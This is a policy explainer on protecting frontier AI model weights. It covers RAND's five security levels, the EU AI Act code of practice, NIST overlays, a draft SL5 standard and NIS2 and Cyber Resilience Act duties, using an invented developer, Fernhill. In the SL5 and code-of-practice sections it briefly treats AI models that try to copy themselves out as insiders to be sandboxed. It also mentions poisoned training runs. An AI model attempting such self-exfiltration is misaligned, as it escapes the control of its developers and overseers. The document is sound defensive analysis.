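Most attackers look for easy victims. A state intelligence service that wants a particular model can target its developer for years and try another route whenever one fails. Even good evidence that certified companies suffer fewer breaches would therefore be weak evidence that certification stops such a service. A developer can hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, follow NIST SP 800-53 and have a clean SOC 2 report, and still have chosen all its controls to stop ordinary criminals.

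### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on the strongest attacker a system should be able to stop. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and military takeover, and estimates which kinds of attacker could use each. It assigns each defence to the lowest level that needs it.

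| Level | What the system should stop | Some of the measures it adds | Outside standard it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts and completely untargeted attacks | Multi-factor authentication, least privilege, access logs | The lowest stage of CISA's "zero trust" model |
| SL2 | Most moderate-effort attacks by professional hackers | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys, external security reviews | NIST's Secure Software Development Framework |
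| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of defence | NIST SP 800-171 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers | FedRAMP High |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for the weights, eight independent layers | Protection equivalent to that for US Top Secret compartmented information |

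Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in a server's memory and lets only approved code read it, so the server's administrator can't read it.

RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the other four levels. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach and expected developers to need help from the national security community to achieve it.

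RAND's overview of the levels mentions neither ISO/IEC 27001 nor SOC 2. It includes SP 800-53 at SL4 through FedRAMP High, which is one of about 40 measures. A developer with a FedRAMP High authorisation has therefore completed one of these measures, and only for the systems inside its authorisation boundary.

Many SL2 measures, such as logging and external reviews, are part of any well-run certified programme, so SL2 is a reasonable guess for a developer that takes its audits seriously. But RAND's threat model for SL2 leaves out insiders, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Developers generally don't publish their level. In an undated talk published by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, a contributor to the SL5 draft discussed below estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting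 on SL4. This is one expert's impression.

Fernhill, the invented developer, shows why it is hard to claim a security level. Its hardware keys are an SL2 measure, its two-person rule for copying weights belongs to SL3, and its limit on outgoing data resembles an SL4 measure. But Fernhill is at SL2 at best, because it has no insider threat programme and five administrators can still read the weights in server memory. RAND warns that extra spending against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere, because thieves will exploit the weaker area.

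RAND's estimates of what attackers can do cover a single operation, and RAND notes that many attempts together are more likely to succeed than one. If Fernhill has a 95% chance of stopping each operation and faces 20 independent operations over several years, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Public evidence can't settle this, since many of the national security experts told RAND that the great majority of such attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and no accredited body issues an SL3 certificate.

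A developer's secrets also include the methods and know-how behind its models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies a similar five-level scale to these and lists 44 ways to steal them. Encrypted storage and limits on outgoing data don't protect an idea well, because a short conversation can be enough to give it away.

### Which assumptions fail in a training data centre

The February 2026 gap analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards, including the three covered here, with the way training clusters work. Two of the mismatches it found concerned monitoring and incident response. The standards rely on inspection points that the networks between accelerators lack, and on defenders being able to isolate a machine with little disruption.

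Another mismatch is that an AI developer has less bargaining power with its suppliers. A security team that distrusts a product can normally buy a different one, or refuse to pay until the manufacturer fixes it, but few companies make accelerators and the network hardware that connects them. The developer also has more to worry about, because accelerators, network cards and switches all run firmware that it has to trust.

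The standards also mostly assume that a thief needs access to a system or a building. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals, called emanations, from which a well-equipped spy nearby may be able to recover data. Governments shield rooms that hold classified material to contain these signals. The Foundation for American Innovation found that data-centre standards rarely recommend enough protection outside classified settings.

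The standards also have no common terms for incidents such as stolen weights, manipulated checkpoints and poisoned training runs. If one developer records a poisoned run as "data corruption" and another records it as an intrusion, it is hard to compare their incidents or check whether their response plans cover the same events.

The Foundation for American Innovation nevertheless says its finding "does not suggest that existing standards are wrong or insufficient" for the environments they were written for. It recommends starting from NIST's High baseline and documenting where accelerator and management networks need something different. Until a dedicated standard exists, it would have developers do three things:

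- treat checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system
- put the management plane in "Tier 0", the most protected group of systems
- write response plans specifically for AI incidents, allowing for intruders who stay hidden a long time and for slow recoveries

Keeping the existing standards as a foundation makes sense because state attackers can also use stolen passwords, and they have no reason to risk their best tools against a company that is a year behind on software updates. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-implemented security foundations are important. The weakness of this approach is that every developer has to tailor the standards itself, and according to the analysis, improvised sets of controls give outsiders no consistent basis for judging them.

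### The EU's security duty for the most capable models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but the Act doesn't define "adequate". It presumes that a model falls into this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The EU's voluntary code of practice provides the details, and a developer that doesn't sign it has to demonstrate compliance in another way. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, named ISO/IEC 27001, NIST 800-53, SOC 2, the NIS2 Directive and the Cyber Resilience Act. It also warned that significant changes were likely before the next version, so older articles that quote this list may mislead a developer.

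Under the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (10 July 2025), a developer first sets a Security Goal, which names the attackers its security should stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any others the developer expects given its models' current and likely future capabilities. The minimum is therefore close to RAND's SL3. The goal must also cover states if the developer expects them to attack, and the developer of a leading model would find it hard to deny expecting this.

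Appendix 4 lists the measures for reaching the goal. A developer can replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective, and can phase measures in as a model becomes more capable. The table compares the measures with the three standards. "Yes" means all three require the measure in substance, provided the system is in scope and the developer hasn't excluded the control. "In part" means only some of them do, or they leave out something important.

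| Measure in Appendix 4 | Already required? | Closest controls, and what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **General security** | | |
| Multi-factor authentication, strong passwords, no shared accounts, zero trust network | In part | IA-2 requires multi-factor authentication; 8.5 and CC6.1 name no method |
| Filtering of suspicious email | In part | SI-8, from the Moderate baseline; 8.7 and CC6.8 cover malware in general |
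| Rules for removable media | Yes | 7.10, MP-7, CC6.7 |
| Regular software updates | Yes | 8.8, SI-2, CC7.1 |
| **Protecting unreleased weights** | | |
| A register of every device and place that stores weights | In part | CM-12, if the company names weights in the blank; 5.9 covers assets in general |
| Alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device | In part | 8.12 and CC6.7 are general; SC-7(10) is in no baseline |
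| Encryption in transit and storage, with at least 256-bit security | In part | 8.24, SC-8, SC-28, CC6.7; the company chooses the strength |
| Decryption only into temporary memory | No | |
| Confidential computing, where appropriate | No | |
| Restricted physical access, with inspections for unauthorised people and devices | In part | 7.2, PE-3 and CC6.4 cover entry |
| **Interfaces to the weights** | | |
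| Access only for necessary people and software, checked every six months | In part | 5.18, AC-6(7), CC6.3; the company chooses the interval |
| Security review of software that can reach the weights | In part | 8.29, SA-11, CC8.1; the depth of the review is open |
| Hardened interfaces, for example with limits on output | No | |
| Few people with unrestricted access | Yes | 8.2, AC-6, CC6.3; like the code, they set no number |
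| **Insiders, including AI models** | | |
| Background checks | In part | 6.1 and PS-3 require screening; SOC 2 has only a point of focus |
| Training to recognise insider threats | In part | AT-2(2); the other two require general training |
| Sandboxes around models | No | |
| Checks of training data for tampering | In part | SI-7, if the company names training data; it misses data poisoned before arrival |
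| **Testing and response** | | |
| Independent external reviews | Yes | The audits themselves; CA-2(1) from the Moderate baseline |
| Frequent red-teaming (simulated attacks) | In part | CA-8 requires penetration tests, in the High baseline only |
| Bug bounties and a channel for outsiders' reports | In part | RA-5(11) requires a channel; none requires bounties |
| Tests of staff integrity | No | |
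| Tools that detect intrusions on networks and devices | Yes | 8.16, SI-4, CC7.2; they leave the choice of tool open |
| A team that handles alerts and incidents | Yes | 5.26, IR-4, CC7.4 |

Six of the 24 measures are already required, 13 are required in part, and five are new. A developer whose audits cover its training cluster will usually have some version of each of the 13 in place but has to tighten it, for example by reviewing access every six months instead of every year. Of the new measures, confidential computing and hardened interfaces would have helped most with the routes to the weights that Fernhill found in its access review, because administrators could no longer have read the weights just by running the servers.

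The three standards can still serve as evidence. The code requires a developer to describe how far its measures align with international standards or other guidance, and gives the RAND report as an example. Samwald and colleagues also accept that an international standard may count where it addresses the same points as the code. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can therefore support the rows marked "yes" if its scope includes the relevant systems, but it can't support the other rows.

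The security commitment doesn't cover a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing the less capable model, but the exemption means that a developer's duty to protect a model can end because someone else openly released a more capable one.

The European Commission enforces the duty through its AI Office. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, according to the dates in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can request information, demand access to a model, order its recall, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

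Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as Samwald and colleagues make clear. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the code could become a minimum standard of practice outside the EU too. The code comes closer to protecting weights than any of the three general standards, because a developer can't meet it by leaving weights off its list of assets. However, no independent auditor has to confirm that the Security Goal is ambitious enough, so a lot depends on how closely the AI Office reads what developers send it. The code's deadlines for reporting stolen weights apply separately.

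### NIST's overlays for AI systems

The gap analysis recommends extending SP 800-53 with overlays, which add to or change its controls for a particular kind of system. NIST started its own AI overlay project, COSAiS, in 2025 and renamed it COSIS on 20 October 2026. Besides the overlays for agents and AI developers mentioned earlier, the project page lists one for generative AI, such as a chatbot, and one for predictive AI, such as software that screens loan applications. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an outline of the predictive AI overlay in January 2026, but it has not published a full draft of any overlay. It wrote the outline for a workshop discussion, with comments due by 13 February.

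Fernhill would need the overlay for developers, which NIST plans to base on its advice about secure model development and managing the misuse of powerful models. The advice on secure development identifies the parts of a model that matter most for security, which would give assessors an agreed starting point. But NIST's description of the use cases marks the mapping for developers "resources pending", so it may not appear soon. The project also aims to protect AI systems in general, and in what it has published so far NIST has not promised enough protection to stop a state.

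### A draft standard for SL5

A second extension of SP 800-53 is designed to defend against that attacker. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of an SL5 standard for a non-profit task force whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. They assume an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and access that a state has built up over decades. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and special hardware. A complete standard would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines.

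The draft puts the weights in "weight enclaves". Every system that reads them directly, whether for training, answering prompts or studying how the model works, runs inside an enclave, and each enclave must fit in one building. Researchers write code and run most experiments in a larger surrounding network with no internet connection. If that network spans several sites, traffic between them passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose it.

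The hardware limit on outgoing data described earlier applies at the edge of each enclave and is meant to prevent theft even if every other defence fails.

The overlay makes general controls more specific. CM-7(5) requires a system to block all software except programs on an approved list, and the organisation decides what goes on the list. Thiergart and colleagues add that all code for an enclave must first pass testing and be cryptographically signed, and that nobody may write and run code interactively inside the enclave. An assessor could check both rules, whereas an organisation could meet the original control even with a very long list.

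The buildings follow US rules for rooms that hold intelligence material. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, shielding keeps radio signals in, and wireless devices are forbidden. Visitors enter through two interlocking doors that let one person through at a time.

Staff fall into five sensitivity levels. Those at the lowest level get basic checks and sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement. Those at the highest are interviewed, as are their references, and accept intensive monitoring and restrictions on what they do after leaving. Only they may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Operations on weights also require dual authorization.

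Some of the necessary hardware doesn't exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators still depends on the server's main processor, and that manufacturers' threat models leave out physical attacks. Developers would have to influence chip designs years before they need the chips.

The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in training data, and whether long-distance links between enclaves can be secured against a state. If those links can't be secured, training one model across several data centres may become impractical. This version has no measures aimed specifically at AI models that try to copy themselves out, although Thiergart and colleagues treat such models as a kind of insider and expect the other defences to help.

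The biggest limitation for a company like Fernhill is that a network with no outside connections can't serve customers. The draft is mainly for a developer whose models do most of its AI research and are worth more inside the company than as a product. Fernhill depends on its API, so it could train a model in an enclave but would have to take the weights out to sell access. RAND's SL5 has the same difficulty, since it makes an exception for models in production and recommends developing new hardware for them. No published standard yet describes how to offer a model to the public with SL5 protection.

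### Cost, research speed and vetting

The most obvious objection is cost, since shielded buildings and round-the-clock guards are expensive and a developer that pays for them competes with others that don't. The task force wants developers to prepare early enough that, from 2028 or 2029, they can adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to. A developer could then put off the daily inconvenience until its models justify it, but it couldn't put off the building work. It would also have only its old defences against a theft during those six months.

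A developer that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on security, because a stolen model may also harm people who never did business with the developer. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national effort to reach SL5. This fits RAND's view that private companies can't get there alone, but it would also tie developers more closely to one government.

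Researchers have a different complaint, which is that testing and signing every code change would slow their work. Suppose a Fernhill researcher who studies a model's internals normally tries ten small changes to her code in an eight-hour day. If testing and signing took two hours per change, and each change depended on the result of the last, she could try only four. Better tools could shorten the wait, and she could first test her code on a smaller model outside the enclave. The problem would be worst for safety research that needs direct access to the newest model's weights.

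Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests interfaces that let people work with a model without being able to copy it, which would make the number matter less. Some experts expected limits on outgoing data to be very useful and cheap, while others expected them to fail and to get in the way of legitimate work. Judging by Fernhill's own limits, the optimists seem right about training clusters, but an API gives a patient thief more opportunity.

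The limits of private vetting are harder to overcome. A government that grants a security clearance can consult intelligence records and share warnings with other agencies. An employer can mostly check references and public records, and even those checks are restricted by privacy and employment laws that vary by country. RAND's list of attacks includes placing a candidate in a job and extorting an existing employee. Checks at hiring cannot identify an honest engineer whose family will be threatened two years later.

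Thiergart and colleagues describe their staff levels as the closest feasible private equivalent to government clearances, and suggest that developers may need classified contracts, information from the authorities or new laws. Technical measures can partly make up for the remaining weakness. If no single employee can move weights, a spy has to recruit two, and a slow outgoing connection means that even two would need a long time to get the weights out. People still have to maintain the hardware and software that enforce these rules, so the risk remains with a smaller group.

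### Anthropic's delayed training run

Developers rarely say publicly that security has delayed a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in full. Anthropic had decided that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". It delayed pretraining mainly to gain time to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

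Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision. The passage doesn't mention a RAND level, a certificate, a particular weakness, or how the six weeks were split between security and alignment. It therefore isn't evidence that anyone had stolen weights or that Anthropic's audits had failed.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The article describes a delay to a public release, which is a separate measure in Amodei's essay. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic is replacing other companies' software with its own code to make its weights harder to steal. RAND's SL5 benchmark similarly sets a strict limit on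 who may supply software. At SL1, however, RAND advises companies to rely on established security products because home-made ones are more likely to introduce new flaws. Anthropic's approach will help only if its own code is better than the software it replaces.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't check this. They also can't check how much the security improves, since Anthropic hasn't published a measure of it from before the delay. Auditors could find out under Amodei's proposals for legislation, which include having them stage cyberattacks on AI developers to see how well the developers protect their weights.

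## Whether NIS2 applies, and how compliance is judged

Amodei's proposals would need new legislation, but European authorities can already inspect the security of many companies under the NIS2 Directive. The directive doesn't name AI developers among them, so a developer has to work out for itself whether it is covered.

### The scope test

The *NIS 2 Directive* (European Parliament and Council, 2022) applies to a company that belongs to one of the types listed in its two annexes, is large enough, and provides services or carries out activities in the EU. Annex I lists the more critical sectors, such as energy and digital infrastructure. An AI developer could match several types.

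| Type of entity | Annex | When a developer might match it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing service provider | I | It sells access to its model through an API |
| Data centre service provider | I | It rents out data-centre capacity |
| Online search engine provider | II | Its chatbot searches the web for users |
| Research organisation | II | Its primary goal is applied research that it means to exploit commercially |

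The last type fits a laboratory with little to sell yet. It fits Fernhill, the fictional developer, less well because Fernhill depends on its API for revenue.

The directive normally covers only medium-sized and large companies. Under the EU's size rules, a company is at least medium-sized if it has 50 or more staff, or if its turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. It is large if it has 250 or more staff, or if its turnover exceeds €50 million and its balance sheet exceeds €43 million. The financial limits matter because some AI developers have few employees but high turnover and large assets. A laboratory with 40 staff, a turnover of €60 million and assets of €100 million counts as large. The staff and finances of linked companies usually count too, so a small European subsidiary of a large group will usually be treated as large.

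Large companies of a type listed in Annex I are essential entities. Most medium-sized Annex I companies and most Annex II companies are important entities. Some guides wrongly call every Annex I company essential.

The last step is to find which country supervises the company. For cloud and data-centre providers, this is the country of their main establishment, where they mostly take their cybersecurity decisions. If they take those decisions outside the EU, it is the EU country where they carry out cybersecurity operations or, failing that, where they have the most employees. The location of the servers doesn't matter. If Fernhill made its security decisions in California and its only EU presence was a sales office of 30 people in Dublin, an Irish authority would supervise it.

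Without an EU office, Fernhill would have to appoint a representative in an EU country where it offers its service. If it didn't, any EU country where it provides the service could take legal action against it. Prices in euros or references to European customers could be enough to show that a company offers services in the EU, but a website that Europeans can open is not.

### Whether an API is a cloud service

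Article 6 defines a cloud computing service as a digital service that gives users broad remote access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources" and lets them administer those resources on demand. Recital 33, part of the directive's explanatory introduction, describes each element of the definition.

| Element | Meaning in recital 33 | Fernhill's API |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand administration | Users can set up capacity, such as server time, without the provider's staff | Customers can raise their usage themselves but never choose a server |
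| Broad remote access | Users connect over a network from many kinds of device | Yes |
| Scalable | The provider allocates resources flexibly as demand changes | Yes |
| Elastic pool | The provider adds and releases resources with demand | Yes |
| Shareable | Many users share the equipment, with separate processing for each | Yes |
| Computing resources | Servers and storage, but also software, applications and services | Yes, if a model counts as software or an application |

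The main argument that NIS2 covers Fernhill's API comes from the last row. Recital 33 names software as a service as a form of cloud computing, and a customer who sends text to Fernhill is using Fernhill's software on shared machines. The API also scales across several physical servers and charges customers for what they use, which the law firm CMS lists among the practical signs of a cloud service. Recital 34 also states that new kinds of cloud service are expected to appear.

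On the narrower reading, the customer buys answers and gets no access to computing resources. Like someone using a translation website, they can't install a program or set up storage. The directive's structure supports this reading, because search engines, online marketplaces and social networks have their own entries in Annex II even though they also run on shared servers that grow with demand. If every such service were a cloud service, they would all belong in Annex I and the separate entries would have little purpose. The wording is also stricter than in the previous directive, from 2016, which required only access to the pool of computing resources and did not mention on-demand administration.

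The official texts don't settle whether an AI service counts as a cloud service under NIS2. The Danish Agency for Digital Government's definition of a cloud service closely follows the directive's. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposal to expand Europe's computing capacity, takes its definition of a cloud service from NIS2 and its definition of an AI system from the AI Act, but one product can meet both. *OpenAI's cybersecurity is probably regulated by NIS*, a commentary on Britain's separate rules, says Anthropic's API may be a cloud service and notes that the British regulator counts some online software as one. No EU authority or leading developer appears to have taken a public position. Cloud providers have to register, but under the directive only authorities can access the EU-wide register, so outsiders can't check who has registered.

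The broader reading seems more likely to prevail for an API sold to businesses, because the recital's references to software and applications are hard to reconcile with a narrower one. The argument is stronger if customers can store files, train their own version of the model or reserve capacity, since they are then administering resources in the ordinary sense. It is more doubtful for a consumer chatbot. Fernhill decides to register as a cloud provider. With 400 employees, it is a large company and therefore an essential entity.

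### Data centres

A company that rents data centre space to others, as Fernhill's host does, is a data centre service provider even if it offers no cloud service. Recital 35 excludes data centres that a company owns and runs for its own purposes, so Fernhill would not become a data centre service provider by building a site for its own training cluster.

That exclusion would not cover Fernhill if it rented half of the building to another developer, because it would then be providing a data centre service. A separate company in Fernhill's group that owned the site and ran it only for Fernhill could also fall outside the exclusion, because the directive defines an "entity" as a legal person and the company would be running the site for somebody else. The exclusion also applies only to the definition of a data-centre provider, so a developer that the directive covers as a cloud provider still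 has to protect its own data centre as one of its systems.

### What a covered developer has to do

Article 21 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures, including at least ten kinds. Fernhill already has something under each heading.

| Kind of measure | Example at Fernhill |
|---|---|
| Policies on risk analysis and system security | A risk assessment that includes the theft of a checkpoint |
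| Incident handling | Rules on who can cut an outside connection |
| Business continuity, backups and crisis management | Encrypted copies of checkpoints |
| Supply chain security | Security terms in the contract with the data-centre host |
| Secure purchasing, development and maintenance | Trying a fix on 40 servers before installing it on the rest |
| Checks on whether the measures work | Attempts to copy a dummy checkpoint out of the cluster |
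| Basic cyber hygiene and training | Teaching staff to recognise fake sign-in pages |
| Cryptography | Encryption keys in a system of their own |
| Staff security, access control and asset management | Reviews of who can read checkpoints |
| Multi-factor authentication and secure communications, where appropriate | Hardware keys, and separate phones for emergencies |

Fernhill needs more than an example in each row to comply. Its measures must together provide security that fits the risks, taking into account the state of the art, relevant standards and cost. A company that finds a shortfall has to correct it "without undue delay". Fernhill has given itself until June 2027 to remove five administrators' ability to read weights in server memory. An auditor might accept that date, but a supervisor could ask why the work takes so long.

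Under Article 20, the company's management body, such as its board, must approve the measures, oversee them and take cybersecurity training. Its members can be liable if the company breaks Article 21. Fernhill's directors therefore can't leave cybersecurity entirely to the head of security. The directive doesn't require countries to make individual managers liable to outsiders who suffer damage.

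The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets out the measures in detail for cloud providers, data-centre providers and some other digital companies. It doesn't cover research organisations, so a laboratory that falls under NIS2 only as a research organisation has less detailed EU rules to follow.

The Commission based the regulation's technical annex on standards including ISO/IEC 27001, but the recitals are stricter in some places. ISO/IEC 27001 lets a company decide how much risk to accept, whereas recital 11 describes risk acceptance as being for "exceptional cases". Under recital 24, companies should manage intangible as well as tangible assets and list them in an inventory, so a developer could hardly justify leaving out its model weights. Under recital 12, monitoring should be able to detect attacks by spotting unusual inbound and outbound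 traffic, which supports Fernhill's alerts on outgoing data.

Some of the annex's requirements apply only where appropriate, applicable or feasible, and a company that skips one on those grounds has to document why. This record is similar to a Statement of Applicability, except that a public authority may read the reasons and disagree.

### Whether the duties reach the training cluster

Article 21 of NIS2 covers the systems a company uses "for their operations or for the provision of their services". Fernhill's training cluster serves no customers, but training models is plainly part of Fernhill's operations, so the wording covers the cluster. Recital 83 adds that the duties apply whether the company maintains its systems itself or pays someone else to do so. Recital 88 mentions industrial espionage and the protection of trade secrets, which describes the theft of weights well.

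The best argument for leaving the cluster out is that the directive is mainly meant to keep important services running. Article 21 refers to limiting the effect of incidents on customers and other services, and no customer would notice if the cluster stopped for a week. But this argument is weaker for theft and tampering. Someone who steals a checkpoint can use it to look for ways around the live API's safety filters, and a flaw planted during training reaches every customer once Fernhill releases the model.

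The NIS2 duties probably reach the cluster, though a supervisor with limited staff might well inspect the API first. The duties fall on each legal entity, so a developer could weaken the case that they reach the cluster by putting it in a separate company that sells nothing. That company might then be a research organisation. The company that runs the API would still have to manage the risk of receiving a sabotaged model from it.

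Even if NIS2 applies to Fernhill, it doesn't specify how strong the protection must be. "Appropriate to the risks" could mean a defence against criminals or against a state, and neither Article 21 nor the regulation's recitals refer to anything like RAND's security levels. An authority would have to base its argument for a particular level on the value of the weights and the harm a thief could do with them.

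### Inspections, orders and fines

Authorities supervise essential entities before anything has gone wrong. They can investigate an important entity only once they have evidence or another indication that it may have broken the rules. A newspaper article or a complaint from the public can be enough.

| Power | Essential entity | Important entity |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | At any time, including random checks | After an indication of an infringement |
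| Security audits | Regular, targeted or in response to an incident | Targeted, after an indication of an infringement |
| Binding orders with deadlines | Yes | Yes |
| An officer who monitors the company for a set period | Yes | No |
| Temporary suspension of a certification, or of a chief executive | Yes, as a last resort | No |
| Highest possible fine, at least | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover | €7 million or 1.4% of worldwide turnover |

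The higher of the two amounts applies, and countries may set higher limits. In both columns, the percentage gives the higher amount once turnover exceeds €500 million. If Fernhill's turnover were €800 million, the limit would be at least €16 million as an essential entity and €11.2 million as an important one. An authority can't impose a NIS2 fine for conduct that has already led to a fine under the GDPR, but it can still issue orders.

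NIS2 has no pass mark. Suppose the supervisor inspects Fernhill and objects that five administrators can read weights in memory. It tells Fernhill its preliminary findings, gives it time to reply and then explains its decision in writing. It might order Fernhill to move the weights into isolated enclaves within six months. If Fernhill ignores the order, the supervisor can set a final deadline, and only after that can it seek to suspend a certification or bar the chief executive from managing the company until Fernhill acts.

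The supervisory authority can also order a targeted audit by an independent body. The company normally pays, as it does for an ISO/IEC 27001 audit, but the authority receives the results. When the authority sets a fine, it has to consider how serious and long-lasting the infringement was, whether it was deliberate and how well the company cooperated. Failing to report a significant incident or giving the authority false information about security measures always counts as serious.

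### What an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is worth

The directive encourages companies to use international standards, and recital 7 of the implementing regulation says that standards can help them demonstrate compliance. Fernhill's certificate is therefore useful evidence. But the directive contains no presumption of conformity for certified companies, so a supervisor can accept the certificate as genuine and still find an infringement.

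| Question for the supervisor | What Fernhill's certificate contributes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company manage its risks? | Independent auditors examined its procedure | Whether it accepted risks that the law would not |
| Which systems did the auditors examine? | Those in the scope statement | The training cluster, if the scope covers only the API |
| Do the measures work today? | Auditors checked some of them at the last audit | Everything that has changed since |
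| Has management done its part? | The standard requires leadership to be involved | Whether the directors approved the legal measures and took training |
| Has the company registered and reported incidents? | Very little | The legal duties themselves |

Scope is likely to cause the most trouble, because a company chooses the scope of its certificate, whereas Article 21 covers all the systems it uses for its operations. Supervisors can ask for the evidence behind an audit, so Fernhill should keep its audit reports and Statement of Applicability ready. A SOC 2 Type 2 report may be more informative about individual controls, because it includes the accountant's tests.

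ENISA published its non-binding *NIS2 Technical Implementation Guidance* in 2025 to help companies apply the regulation. For each requirement, it gives advice, examples of evidence and a mapping to standards such as ISO/IEC 27001. The mapping helps a company find documents it already has, but a matching control number doesn't show that the company runs the control on the right systems. For example, Fernhill could produce its records for control 8.16 as evidence of monitoring, but they wouldn't cover the training cluster if it had only monitored the API.

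Countries can give certificates more weight. Belgium's NIS2 law lets essential entities use a suitably scoped ISO/IEC 27001 certificate to gain a presumption of conformity, which the authority can rebut. Countries may also require companies to use products and services certified under EU schemes. The scheme for cloud services would be the obvious choice for a developer's host, but the EU had not adopted it by June 2026, when the Commission said work on it would resume.

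### National laws and the proposed changes

NIS2 is a directive, so authorities generally cannot enforce it against a company until their country has passed a law to implement it. The deadline for passing these laws was 17 October 2024, and many countries missed it. *NIS2 for hosting providers and their clients*, a blog post, reports that the Commission sent formal warnings to 19 countries in May 2025 and that Germany's law took effect in December 2025.

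On 8 July 2026, the Commission announced that it was taking Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice (The News International, *EU takes Ireland, Spain, France and Netherlands to court over cybersecurity rules*, 2026). Ireland faces a penalty of €2.8 million plus daily fines (The Irish Times, *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines*, 2026). The most visible enforcement of NIS2 so far has therefore been against governments. According to Kitson's *Ireland faces EU financial sanctions over NIS2 delay* (2026), the complaint is that they failed to transpose the directive fully. Some of its rules may therefore already be in national law.

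The Irish delay matters to AI developers because many US technology companies run their European business from Dublin. The implementing regulation binds Fernhill directly, but until Ireland completes its law, the Irish authority may lack the powers to inspect or fine Fernhill. Other countries can't simply do so instead, because only the country of main establishment has jurisdiction over a cloud provider.

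The rules may also change under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive as regards simplification measures* (2026), published on 20 January, which would amend NIS2 and simplify the rules on jurisdiction. Morrison Foerster's *Easing the NIS2 Burden* explains that the proposal would narrow the directive's scope, adjust how closely authorities supervise companies and limit countries' freedom to add stricter rules in some areas. The main security duties would stay much the same. Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes targeted amendments to NIS2 to simplify compliance* describes it as a second round of changes, after the Digital Omnibus of November 2025. A developer that is only just large enough to be an essential entity has reason to watch the final text, because lighter supervision could spare it routine inspections, though it would still have to do the security work.

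Fernhill's customers may make security demands before any authority does. Article 21 requires every covered company to consider the weaknesses of its direct suppliers, and recital 85 encourages it to write security measures into its contracts with them. A German electricity company that uses Fernhill's API can therefore ask who has access to the model and how Fernhill would detect tampering, even if the API turns out not to be a cloud service.

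## Which AI products fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, and how they are assessed

Unlike NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act covers products, so a developer has to work out which of its offerings count as products. The Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), entered into force on 10 December 2024. Its reporting duties already apply, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

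The European Commission approved its guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an independent guide, the Commission will formally adopt it once all the language versions are ready. The guidance isn't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities are likely to follow it. Many of its worked examples appeared in a March draft, the Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026).

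### What counts as a product

A product with digital elements is software or hardware that connects to a device or network, together with any remote processing it depends on. The Act applies when a company supplies such a product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even for free.

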